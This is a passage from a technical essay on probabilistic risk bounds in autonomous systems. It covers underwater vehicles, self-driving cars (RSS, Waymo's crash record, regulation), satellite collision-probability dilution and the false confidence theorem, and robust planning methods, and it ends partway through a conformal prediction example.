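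Total dive time provides a fairer test, because several dives lasted only half an hour. The 16 dives took about 55 hours. At the optimists' rate of one loss per 25 hours, the vehicle would have had an 11% chance of surviving them all. At the pessimists' rate of one per 8.3 hours, the chance would have been about 0.1%. Even the optimists may have overestimated the risk, though the estimates were for travel under ice and some of the dives were only launch and recovery tests. A cautious owner might still prefer the pessimists' figures for a new vehicle, but should not expect them to be accurate.

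AUVs have continued to disappear under ice. In January 2024, the University of Gothenburg lost its vehicle Ran under the Dotson Ice Shelf in West Antarctica. Two years earlier, Ran had travelled more than 1,000 km beneath the same shelf and mapped its underside in detail. Such a record can't establish that the next mission is safe, because a vehicle with a constant 5% risk of loss per mission has a 60% chance of surviving ten missions.

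### Choosing a route by its risk

The Autosub survival curves depend on distance and the broad type of surroundings. Two 60 km routes under the same ice shelf have the same estimated risk, even if one passes through a wide cavity and the other through a narrow gap. The curves can help an owner decide whether to send the vehicle, but a planner can't use them to choose between such routes.

In *Risk-aware Path Planning for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles using Predictive Ocean Models*, Pereira, Binney and colleagues (2013) addressed route choice for gliders, slow AUVs that move by changing their buoyancy. A glider has to surface to fix its position and communicate, and a ship may hit it while it is there. Currents can be as fast as the glider, so it often surfaces far from where its operators intended. Forecasts of the currents help, but they are uncertain.

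Aiming farther from a shipping lane makes the glider less likely to surface in it but can lengthen the route. The risk of collision also depends on how busy the lane is.

The researchers developed two planners that account for errors in ocean current forecasts. One chooses the sequence of waypoints with the lowest expected risk. The other calculates a policy, which tells the glider where to head next from wherever it surfaces. In simulations with realistic currents, both had a lower collision risk than earlier methods. The researchers then used forecasts to plan routes for two gliders at sea. These trials showed that the approach was practical, but collisions are too rare for a few deployments to show how much safer it was.

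These planners search for a low-risk route, whereas the depth planner that Ono and Williams tested in simulation above the sea floor searches for the most efficient route within a risk bound. Unlike the Autosub fault statistics, they account for where the ships and the coast are, where currents may carry the vehicle, and how its next decision could reduce the danger. But they omit flooded actuators and failed networks, which can end a mission on any route. Mission 431 involved both kinds of risk, since the vehicle's collision avoidance failed where the ice was close enough to hit.

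## Can a risk bound make a self-driving car safe enough?

Self-driving fleets cover hundreds of millions of miles, so researchers can count their crashes instead of asking experts to estimate them. The obvious standard for comparison is the rate of deaths from human driving. In principle, a planner could enforce that standard by giving each plan a share of the allowed risk, but each share would be too small for anyone to check.

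### From a death rate to a single plan

American roads had 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a release from the federal road-safety agency. Suppose a car averages 30 mph and makes ten plans a second, or 36,000 an hour. To match the national rate, each plan may carry a risk of

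(1.02 / 100,000,000 per mile) × (30 miles per hour) / (36,000 plans per hour) = 8.5 × 10⁻¹²

or about one in a hundred billion.

A plan that looks several seconds ahead still gets only one share of the allowed risk. If it got more, a planner without a running risk budget could use the larger allowance on the first step every time it replans.

The risk need not be divided equally among plans, since a car on an empty road is in almost no danger. If one plan in a thousand accounted for all the risk, each of those plans could have a risk of about one in 120 million. Limiting injuries instead of deaths also allows a higher risk per plan. Waymo, a robotaxi company, estimates that human drivers have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in the cities where it operates. Matching that rate allows each plan an injury-crash risk of about one in 320 million.

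The planners that Xu and colleagues simulated at a junction used a threshold of 1%, more than a billion times looser than the share for deaths. A car with this threshold may crash much less often than the threshold allows, because it replans and brakes long before most predicted collisions could happen. Its safety then comes from the replanning and braking, so the threshold is a poor guide to its death rate.

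### What prediction model could support that number?

One way to get such a small probability is to assume that prediction errors are Gaussian. If the error in another car's predicted sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.3 m, a risk of 8.5 × 10⁻¹² requires a margin of 6.73 standard deviations, or 2.02 m, which is often practical on a road. But if the true standard deviation is 10% larger, the risk at that margin is 56 times higher. A Gaussian is also the wrong model that far from the mean, where the danger comes from drivers falling asleep or tyres bursting. Data on ordinary lane-keeping contain almost no information about either.

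Measuring the frequency of such events directly takes too long. At 30 mph, the death rate for human driving is one death in 3.3 million hours, or about 370 years of nonstop driving. Ten thousand hours of recorded traffic would have a 0.3% chance of containing an event that rare.

Engineers can also estimate a small probability by multiplying larger ones they can measure. If two sensing systems each miss an object once in 30,000 times, and their failures are independent, both miss it about once in 900 million times. But if 1% of the first system's misses have a cause that also makes the second system miss, such as thick fog, both miss the object about once in 3 million times, which is 300 times as often. The estimate is only as reliable as the evidence for independence, and that evidence again depends on rare events.

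A planner can still use its computed probabilities to choose the less risky of two manoeuvres, because that choice needs only a roughly correct ranking. Huang and colleagues have run a risk-budget planner on a real truck, but their guarantee also depends on the traffic model. No existing data set could confirm a per-plan risk of one in a hundred billion.

### Rules in place of probabilities

The main rival to a probabilistic bound is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed RSS as a mathematical version of five common-sense rules. A car should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It should take care where visibility is limited and avoid any accident it can without causing another.

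RSS is designed so that the car will never cause an accident, provided that other drivers stay within assumed limits. It doesn't rule out all collisions, because a car boxed in on a busy motorway can't stop other cars from steering into it. RSS covers only what another driver might reasonably do, while reachability analysis can cover everything the other car is physically able to do.

For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

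d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car may accelerate at up to a during that time and then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b_max. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its stopping distance, and the last is the front car's stopping distance.

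Suppose both cars are driving at 30 mph (13.4 m/s). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerating at up to 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The safe gap is then 7.08 + 27.79 − 11.24 = 23.6 m, or about 1.8 seconds of driving at 30 mph.

If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must make the "proper response", which means that after the response time it brakes at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof is that the car starts with a safe gap and, whenever the gap becomes unsafe, begins the response early enough to prevent a collision. The car can do the calculation separately for each neighbour and obey the strictest result, which keeps the computation manageable in heavy traffic.

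RSS can also supervise another planner. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which the ordinary planner drives until the car violates an RSS condition. A monitor then switches to the proper response, and switches back once the condition holds with some margin. The ordinary planner could be chance-constrained, so a manufacturer could use both methods.

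### How hard can the car in front brake?

The guarantee depends on the limits that the designer puts into the formula, as the same example shows:

| Assumption changed | Safe gap at 30 mph |
|---|---|
| None | 23.6 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 25.9 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 34.9 m |
| Rear car may manage only 3 m/s² | 32.9 m |
| Rear car always manages 6 m/s² | 14.4 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the rear car can't determine how hard the front car can brake, and that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max. A very high b_max covers almost every case but makes the rear car drive too cautiously for normal traffic, so they want regulators to set reasonable values.

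"Reasonable" here is partly a judgement about likelihood. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) points out that most cars aren't designed to brake above 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but some with better tyres or brakes may exceed this. Any chosen limit may hold most of the time and still fail occasionally. The paper says that calling such a limit the worst case "simply buries the problem". Weast worked at Intel, which owned Mobileye and supported the research, so the criticism doesn't come from a competitor.

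They also found that the original formula misses some collisions because it compares only the positions where the two cars stop. If the rear car has better brakes, it can hit the front car while both are still moving. When both cars are traveling at 25 m/s and the rear car brakes at 1 g but the front car at only 0.3 g, the original formula requires no gap between them, while the corrected one requires 1.4 m.

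Road conditions matter much more. At the same speed, the corrected safe distance is 40.5 m for two cars with fairly good braking, but 727 m if the rear car is on ice and the front car has excellent grip. A single worst-case distance for all roads would be useless on a dry summer day. Parked cars raise the same problem. A child could run out from behind any of them, but traffic would stop if every driver planned for that.

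Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small categories, such as dry, flat roads or hills with ice patches. Engineers would prove safety within each category, and the car would use probabilities to decide which one it is in. If a ball rolled into the street, for example, the car would switch to a category in which a child is likely to appear and drive very slowly. This approach keeps the proofs and makes the uncertainty visible to others, but the car is still unsafe if it chooses the wrong category.

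RSS has a practical advantage because engineers can measure how hard cars brake on a test track, whereas they can't measure a risk of one in a hundred billion. But the formula doesn't estimate how often other drivers exceed the assumed limits, so it can't show whether a car meets a target for deaths per mile.

### How many miles would prove it?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turned to rules partly because they considered statistical proof impractical. They estimated that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours and assumed that society would demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines. Demonstrating that lower rate would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, and would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software. They did not think simulation would avoid the problem, because a simulator that accurately reproduces traffic for one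 version of the software may still miss how people react to an odd manoeuvre in the next.

The rule of three gives a more exact number of miles. Suppose each of n independent trials has a failure probability p. The probability of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a failure rate of p per trial would make the probability of n trials without a failure less than 5%, then a record of n such trials is good evidence against that rate. This probability is about e^(−pn), which equals 0.05 when pn = ln 20, or almost exactly 3. After n trials without a failure, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

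To show a death rate below 1.02 per 100 million miles, a fleet must drive 294 million miles without a death. For the target of one death per billion hours, the same rule requires 3 billion hours without a death, or 90 billion miles. The figure of 30 billion miles is too low because a fleet exactly at the target rate would have a 37% chance of driving that far without a death.

The thousandfold improvement is also an assumption, and the human accident rate it starts from looks too high. One fatal accident per million hours at 30 mph is 3.3 per 100 million miles, about three times the official death rate. Compared with the official rate, the proposed target is about 300 times safer than human driving.

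The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. Given the death rate of the time, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was as safe as human drivers. That would take a hundred test cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving alone before selling their cars.

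### Waymo's record

Ten years later, Waymo's fleet has driven almost that far. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Quartz (2026) reports over 220 million through March, so the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, the fleet would reach 294 million miles in a few more weeks, but 90 billion would take about 450 years.

The rule of three applies only to a record without deaths, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 465 million miles. Drivers at the national average rate would cause about 2.8 deaths over 271.3 million miles. That is too few for a useful comparison, so Waymo does not yet report deaths separately.

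Injuries are common enough to compare. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports Waymo's headline result of 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company's detailed figures, in crashes per million miles, are:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
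| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The human figures come from police reports in the same areas, with more weight on the districts where Waymo drives most. For injuries, Waymo raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of crashes that drivers don't report. Without that correction, the reduction in injuries would still be about 74%. The airbag comparison isn't corrected for unreported crashes. The reduction in serious injuries is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with an expected 58, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

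The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found fewer crashes, but by a smaller margin. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The two analyses differ most on San Francisco. The institute found a 35% reduction there and a 76% reduction in Phoenix, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Waymo's own figures for injury crashes show a 90% reduction in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix.

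The choice of human benchmark may explain part of this. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, but the human benchmark for San Francisco is more than three times the one for Phoenix. The studies may also have counted different kinds of crash. Both studies support the claim that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates, but the size of the advantage is less certain.

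### A low crash rate is not a bound on each plan

Waymo's crash rate describes the whole service, including its sensors, software, maintenance and the remote staff who advise cars in unusual situations. It would be the same whether or not the planner computed a probability. A planner's risk bound applies to one plan before the car carries it out and covers only the hazards in the model.

A car can therefore have a low average injury rate and still make a reckless decision. Suppose that once in every ten million miles, a car makes a turn with a 1% risk of injuring someone. This would raise a rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles by 0.001, too little to notice. A planner with a sound risk bound would reject the turn. The average can also be poor even though every plan meets its bound, for example if the sensors overlook cyclists at night.

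The average also combines many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that the constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles. Starting again from zero after every change, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest, seems too strict for injuries, though the objection to relying on old miles still holds for deaths. The fleet drives 20 million miles in about five weeks. If a new release doubled the injury rate, the expected number of injury crashes over that distance would rise from about 13 to 27. That is enough to detect a serious mistake within weeks, but only after people have been hurt.

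RSS differs again in measuring safety by responsibility. Waymo's count of roughly 180 injury crashes includes 88 front-to-rear collisions, regardless of fault. Under RSS, the rear car is normally responsible for such a collision, so if a human driver ran into the back of a Waymo, it would not count as the Waymo's failure.

### Driving into a closed lane

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, another Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

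Waymo told Sataua that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department objected to "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". Similar incidents in May had led to restrictions and corrective changes, but the cars kept entering construction zones.

Waymo's crash record is a weak defence here because it covers only surface streets. The company says it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison.

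A limit on collision probability might not have kept the cars out of the closed lanes. A closed lane has no traffic in it, so a planner that predicts only the movements of visible vehicles could rate it as the safest lane. The danger comes from workers and machinery further along, and from drivers who don't expect a car there. The RSS distance rule has the same weakness, since a car with nothing ahead easily keeps a safe gap.

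A designer could define entering a closure as a separate failure with its own bound, as Ono and colleagues did with no-fly zones. Aircraft have a map of no-fly zones, but a car may have to recognise a new closure from cones and signs. If a road is closed but the car's software estimates only a 0.01% chance that it is, driving in satisfies a bound of 0.1%. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake, which may be why three of them entered one closure on the same day.

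### What standards and regulators require

ISO 26262, a safety standard for car electronics, sets numerical targets for the probability of random hardware failures, which engineers can estimate by testing components. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that the standard doesn't cover bad driving decisions by a system whose hardware and software are working as designed.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any malfunction. Koopman and colleagues explain that an early draft divided driving situations into known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe. Developers should reduce the known unsafe situations and discover as many of the unknown ones as they can. After the incidents in May, construction closures were a known unsafe situation for Waymo. Under the standard, developers set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, and no single numerical limit applies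 to every car.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. The standard sets no maximum crash rate. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is "safe enough" to release, and later checks that decision against its crash statistics.

The United Nations rule for automated lane keeping on motorways, Regulation No. 157, contains a requirement much like RSS. If another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to impact is longer than

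(closing speed) / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

This assumes the car responds within 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m. An inspector can test this on a track without estimating any probability.

The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles comes closest to an explicit risk bound. It suggests one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative criterion for allowing a system on the market. At 30 mph, that is one death per 300 million miles, about a third of the American rate. Dividing that risk equally among plans made ten times a second would allow each plan a one in 360 billion chance of causing a death. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need to drive 900 million miles without a death to show that its system meets the criterion. Instead of requiring this, the regulation has authorities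 assess the manufacturer's safety management and test results before approval, and requires the manufacturer to report on safety once the vehicles are in service.

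## Can the computed probability be trusted?

When failures are too rare to count, a computed risk is only as accurate as the model used to compute it. Even if the arithmetic is correct, the computed risk can be wrong by a factor of hundreds, because it depends on how often the largest errors occur.

### Far from the mean

If the rover's sideways error is Gaussian, a margin of 4.75 standard deviations from the cliff gives a risk of one in a million. If the real standard deviation is 25% larger than the planner assumes, the margin is only 3.8 real standard deviations, and the risk is 72 in a million. Even a 3% underestimate of the standard deviation doubles the risk. Measuring the standard deviation to within 3% with 95% confidence takes over 2,000 independent measurements, assuming the error is Gaussian.

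Getting the shape of the error distribution wrong can do more damage. Suppose the error's standard deviation is 0.5 m on firm ground but 1.5 m on loose ground, which the rover meets on 1% of its passes. The overall standard deviation is 0.52 m. A planner that uses this correct figure but assumes a Gaussian error keeps a margin of 2.47 m for a risk of one in a million. The true risk is about 500 in a million, nearly all of it on loose ground. Testing could easily miss the problem, because a hundred passes would include only one on loose ground, on average, and half the time its error would be under 1 m, which would be unremarkable on firm ground too.

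An engineer who knows only the mean and standard deviation can fall back on Cantelli's inequality:

Pr(error ≥ k standard deviations) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²)

At 4.75 standard deviations, the upper bound on the risk is 4.2%, over 40,000 times the Gaussian figure. The risk reaches this bound for one distribution, in which the error is 4.75 standard deviations towards the cliff on 4.2% of passes and about 0.2 standard deviations away from it on all the others. A rover that usually estimates its position well but occasionally mistakes one landmark for another could have errors of roughly this kind.

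### When worse data lower the risk

A larger standard deviation raises the computed risk at the cliff but can lower it near a small obstacle. Satellite operators discovered this when they began to calculate collision probabilities.

When two objects in orbit are about to pass close to each other, operators use tracking data to estimate the distance D by which they will miss. Let S be the standard deviation of the error in each direction, and R the combined radius of the two objects. If S is much larger than R, the computed probability of a collision is roughly

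p ≈ (R² / 2S²) × exp(−D² / 2S²)

As S grows, the exponential factor rises towards 1, because a large tracking error could hide a collision course. The first factor falls, because a wider bell curve puts less of its probability on a small target. Past a certain point, the fall outweighs the rise and the computed probability decreases, an effect known as probability dilution.

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, give figures that translate as follows for two objects with a combined radius of 5 m and an estimated miss of 25 m:

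| Standard deviation of the tracking error | Computed probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 8 m | 0.21% |
| 17.5 m | 1.5% |
| 100 m | 0.12% |
| 800 m | 0.002% |

An operator who moves the satellite whenever the probability exceeds one in 10,000 would move it in the first three cases but not in the last, even though the tracking data in that case can barely locate the objects to within a kilometre.

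The mathematics is correct, and in some situations the result makes sense. Balch and colleagues imagine two satellites on course to collide, one with a faulty thruster that fires in a random direction. A stronger push makes a collision less likely. This is aleatory uncertainty, which comes from real random variation. Noisier radar adds epistemic uncertainty, which comes from imperfect knowledge of something fixed, and it doesn't change the satellites' paths. The standard calculation treats both kinds of uncertainty alike.

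As a result, poor data limit how high the computed probability can be. If S is ten times R, the probability can't exceed 0.5%, even when the best estimate is a direct hit. The operator will then be at least 99.5% confident of safety even when the satellites are about to collide. Ratios above ten are normal, because satellites are metres across and tracking errors are usually hundreds of metres.

Operators can compensate by acting on small probabilities, but only up to a point. On a true head-on course, the exponential factor in the formula is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The chance that a threshold T misses the collision is therefore about

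2T × (S/R)²

Balch and colleagues examined a threshold of 4.4 in 10,000, above which NASA's analysts treated an approach as high-risk. With a combined radius of 5 m, this threshold catches 91% of head-on collisions when the tracking error is 50 m, 65% when it is 100 m, and none when it is above 170 m. A threshold of one in 10,000 catches 98% when the error is 50 m and 92% when it is 100 m, but none when it is above about 350 m.

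### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues trace the problem to the rule that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening must add up to one. Any belief an analyst withholds from "they will collide" therefore goes to "they will not collide", even though an analyst with poor data might prefer to withhold belief from both.

Their false confidence theorem generalises the point to almost any method that turns data into a continuous probability distribution for a fixed unknown quantity. For any such method, there is a false proposition to which it will give at least 99% belief at least 95% of the time. The same holds for any other level of belief and any other frequency below 100%.

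The proof uses a region around the true value, small enough that the method gives it more than 1% probability in at most 5% of data sets. In at least 95% of data sets, the method therefore gives at least 99% probability to the false proposition that the true value lies outside the region.

By itself, this shows only that such propositions exist, and nobody would deliberately ask about a tiny region around an unknown true value. Satellite operators have to, though, because the region that counts as a collision is only a few metres across, far smaller than their tracking errors.

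Balch and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which a method may give a false proposition 99% belief at most 1% of the time, 95% belief at most 5% of the time, and so on. Confidence regions meet this standard. To use them, the operator draws an ellipsoid of four standard deviations around each object's estimated position, which contains the true position 99.9% of the time. If the gap between the two ellipsoids is larger than the objects' combined radius, the operator treats the approach as safe. Otherwise, the operator moves the satellite or collects more data to shrink the ellipsoids.

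A real collision gets past this test only if at least one ellipsoid fails to contain its object, which happens at most 0.227% of the time. Poor tracking enlarges the ellipsoids and so causes more alarms, which prevents the false confidence that dilution creates. But the result is still sensitive to the assumed errors, as in the cliff example. The 0.227% cap assumes unbiased Gaussian errors of a known size, and it rises to about 3.3% if the real standard deviations are 25% larger.

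### NASA's reply

In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* (2019), Hejduk, Snow and Newman, analysts who protect NASA's satellites, accept that a low collision probability computed from poor data does not show that a satellite is safe. They still recommend moving a satellite only if the probability exceeds the usual threshold of one in 10,000, however poor the data are. They want positive evidence of danger first because a manoeuvre has its own risks, such as a stuck thruster, and interrupts the satellite's scientific work.

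To find out how much more often more cautious rules would require action, the study examined about 11,000 close approaches by twelve NASA satellites in 2017 and 2018. The table shows how many approaches in the diluted range would have required action under each of three rules. The "highest possible probability" rule shrinks the assumed tracking error until the computed probability peaks, then compares that peak with the threshold.

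| Time of decision before closest approach | Usual probability | Highest possible probability | Overlap with a 95% ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 33 | 75 | 335 |
| 2 days | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 3 days | 59 | 111 | 378 |

The overlap rule requires six to ten times as many manoeuvres as the usual rule. Hejduk and colleagues expected a new radar to multiply the number of tracked objects by three to ten, which would make even doubling the number of manoeuvres unworkable for many missions. The radar would not add any objects to space, so they argue that it would be odd to start dodging objects on ambiguous evidence when operators had accepted the same danger the day before the radar began operating.

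Their other argument is that about 95% of potential collisions involve debris too small to track, so the ambiguous cases add little to a risk that operators already accept. Balch and colleagues call this an ill-advised tolerance of blind risk. They have a point, since the risk from untracked debris is no reason to ignore collisions that operators could avoid. The argument that manoeuvres have downsides of their own is much stronger. If each manoeuvre had even a one-in-10,000 chance of disabling the satellite, a rule that needed more than 10,000 manoeuvres to prevent one collision would lose more satellites than it saved. However, a collision also leaves debris that endangers other satellites.

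Hejduk later worked with the statisticians Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulini and colleagues on a larger comparison. Their 2025 paper, *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, analysed about 76,000 real close approaches. Tracking noise tends to make objects on a collision course look further apart. For example, with errors of 500 m in each direction, the estimated miss distance for a direct hit averages about 630 m. The team therefore calculated how often noise alone would produce an estimated miss as large as the observed one if the objects were about to touch. They proved that the usual collision probability is never higher than this figure.

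With a cut-off of one in 10,000, the usual probability flagged 315 approaches and the new test flagged 11,576, including all 315. Raising the new test's cut-off to 10% reduced its alarms to 5,246, but it then no longer flagged 79 of the 315. Recalculating with tracking errors a tenth as large reduced the new test's alarms much more, to 1,791 at the original cut-off. None of the approaches ended in a collision, so the comparison measures workload and can't show which method is safer.

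### A Bayesian defence

Bayesian statisticians use probability for every kind of uncertainty, so they can defend the diluted figure as correct. Hejduk and colleagues compare the situation to two cars in a large car park. Someone who knows only that both cars are there should think they are unlikely to be side by side. Most pairs of satellites with poorly known positions do miss each other.

Suppose that in a million close approaches, the true miss is equally likely to be anywhere within 5 km of a direct hit, in the plane where the objects pass. The combined radius is 5 m and the tracking error is 500 m. On average, one of the million approaches ends in a collision. The computed probability never exceeds one in 20,000, so an operator who uses NASA's threshold never manoeuvres and prevents no collisions. Yet the million computed probabilities add up to about one, which matches the expected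 number of collisions. An operator who manoeuvres whenever a 99% confidence region touches the danger zone has a 99% chance of preventing the collision, but makes about 93,000 manoeuvres.

Balch and colleagues limit the chance of missing a collision that is going to happen, while Bayesians calculate the chance that a collision is going to happen, given the data. Balch and colleagues' cap of 0.227% and NASA's one in 10,000 therefore refer to different probabilities.

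A Bayesian also doesn't have to believe that worse data make satellites safer. In the example with a tracking error of 100 m, the computed probability was 0.12%. A perfect measurement would almost always reduce it to zero, but 0.12% of the time it would raise it to 100%, in time for the operator to act. An operator who compares the costs of all the options, including further tracking, will account for the value of that measurement, but one who only checks the present probability against a fixed threshold will not.

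The Bayesian figure is only as accurate as its assumption about where satellites are before anyone tracks them. The standard calculation in effect assumes that every offset is equally likely. Balch and colleagues reply that a Bayesian could control the actual frequency of collisions only by starting from the real pattern of traffic in orbit. They say current practice does not do this, and they doubt anyone will soon be able to describe that pattern. If real traffic brings objects together more often than the assumption implies, the computed probabilities will be too low on average, but the ellipsoids will still protect the operator.

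### Which robots have the same problem

A robot faces dilution when a fixed obstacle is small compared with the uncertainty about its position. Examples include a drone near a power line, an underwater vehicle near a mooring cable, and the warehouse robot near a pillar of uncertain position.

Suppose the warehouse robot hits the pillar if its straight path passes within 0.5 m of the pillar's centre, and it plans to pass 1 m from the centre. If the map's sideways error has a standard deviation of 0.25 m, the risk is 2.3%. The risk rises to 16% for a standard deviation of 0.5 m and 24% for 1 m, then falls to 8% for 5 m. A planner with a 10% bound would therefore reject the path at a standard deviation of 0.5 m but accept it at 5 m, even though the map is then ten times less accurate.

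A cliff doesn't cause dilution, because it has no far side where the rover would be safe. Ono and colleagues' planner also avoids dilution near small obstacles, because it keeps the vehicle outside one chosen edge of the obstacle and doesn't count the chance of ending up safely on the other side. Planners that integrate or simulate the chance of hitting the obstacle itself are vulnerable to dilution, including less conservative ones that engineers might otherwise prefer.

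A falling probability can be legitimate for pedestrians, because someone who really may walk in any direction is less likely to reach a particular spot. The designer has to distinguish that randomness from a poor estimate of where the person is now.

Ground robots can often use the cautious rule that NASA's analysts rejected. Unlike a satellite in orbit, a warehouse robot can slow down and look again before it reaches the pillar. The planner could use the ordinary risk calculation for the part of the path where the robot can still stop and gather data. Past that point, it could require the path to avoid a 99% confidence region for the pillar.

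### Guarding against a set of distributions

Distributionally robust planning, which plans for the worst distribution in a chosen set, tackles the other weakness, dependence on one assumed distribution. Its guarantee holds if the true distribution belongs to the set. Ekenberg, Renganathan and Olofsson (2022), in *Distributionally Robust RRT with Risk Allocation*, use the set of all distributions with a given mean and covariance. For a risk of at most δ, the margin then follows from Cantelli's inequality:

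m = √((1 − δ) / δ) × σ

For a 1% risk, the required margin is 9.95 standard deviations, compared with 2.33 for a Gaussian, but the guarantee is much less sensitive to a wrong standard deviation. If the true value is 25% larger than assumed, the guaranteed risk rises only from 1% to 1.6%.

Equal risk shares are especially wasteful with such wide margins. Ekenberg and colleagues reverse the calculation. If the planned path passes an obstacle's edge at a distance d, the risk from that obstacle is at most

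1 / (1 + (d/σ)²)

The tree planner adds exactly this amount for each obstacle at each step and checks that the total stays within Δ. The paper proves that the planner accepts every path that would pass under equal shares of Δ, and it can accept others.

Distant obstacles still add substantially to the computed risk. If the error is Gaussian, an obstacle 100 standard deviations away has no measurable effect on the total, but Cantelli's inequality gives a bound of about one in 10,000. Twenty such obstacles over fifty steps add up to 10%, so a planner with a 1% bound would reject a path through practically open ground.

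The robot-arm planner in *Provably Safe Trajectory Generation for Manipulators Under Motion and Environmental Uncertainties* uses the inequality to handle uncertain obstacles and a neural network to predict the arm's motion. Its guarantee holds for any distribution of obstacle error whose moments the designer knows. For the arm, the proof assumes that each link stays inside a predicted ellipsoid with a stated probability, such as 99.9%. In simulation, the arm reached its goal in 94% of runs under the tracking errors used in training. When the researchers made those errors 25% larger, the success rate fell to 83% and the average time to reach the goal nearly tripled. A run counts as a success only if the arm reaches its goal, so the drop does not measure collisions, but it shows how much the planner depends on the learned model.

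### Learning the set from data

A designer who has recorded many errors can use a smaller set of distributions. In *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026), the set contains every distribution within a Wasserstein distance ε of the distribution of recorded errors. If each distribution is a pile of sand, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other.

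The planner finds the highest risk in the set by moving recorded positions into an obstacle, nearest first, until the average movement over all recorded positions reaches ε. The worst-case risk is the share of positions now inside the obstacle, which is about ε/d if they all started about d away. With a clearance of 0.5 m, the planner can guarantee a risk of at most 1% only if ε is at most 5 mm.

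The method learns the errors once, in advance. If the robot's motion is linear and a controller stabilises it, the planner can use the same error sets along any route. The method constructs these sets from data at selected time steps and calculates how much larger they must be at the other steps, which allows plans of any length. If only position matters for avoiding obstacles, the method learns the distribution of position alone, because learning all of the robot's speeds and angles together would require far more data.

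In simulation, the planner found valid plans through cluttered maps under strict safety limits and outperformed planners that used only the mean and covariance. The guarantee applies to each time step separately, and it holds with a stated level of confidence because the recorded errors may not be representative. The first test used 100 million samples.

The formula for ε explains why the method needs so many. One of its two terms is

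φ × √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

where φ is the widest possible range of the errors, N is the number of samples and β is the accepted chance that the data mislead. Suppose errors can reach 1 m either way, the samples lie about 0.5 m from the obstacle, and β is 0.1%. With 100 million samples, this term alone is 0.37 mm, which allows a worst-case risk of about 0.07%. To guarantee one in a million, the planner would need over 50 trillion samples.

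### Setting the margin from past errors

Conformal prediction needs less data, because it estimates only how large the error might be and leaves its distribution unknown. The designer records the largest deviation from the plan on each of n past drives. For a failure probability α, the margin is the k-th smallest deviation, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Suppose a rover has made 19 drives, with these largest deviations in centimetres:

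12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20, 21, 22, 24, 25, 27, 28, 30, 33, 35, 38, 42, 51, 74

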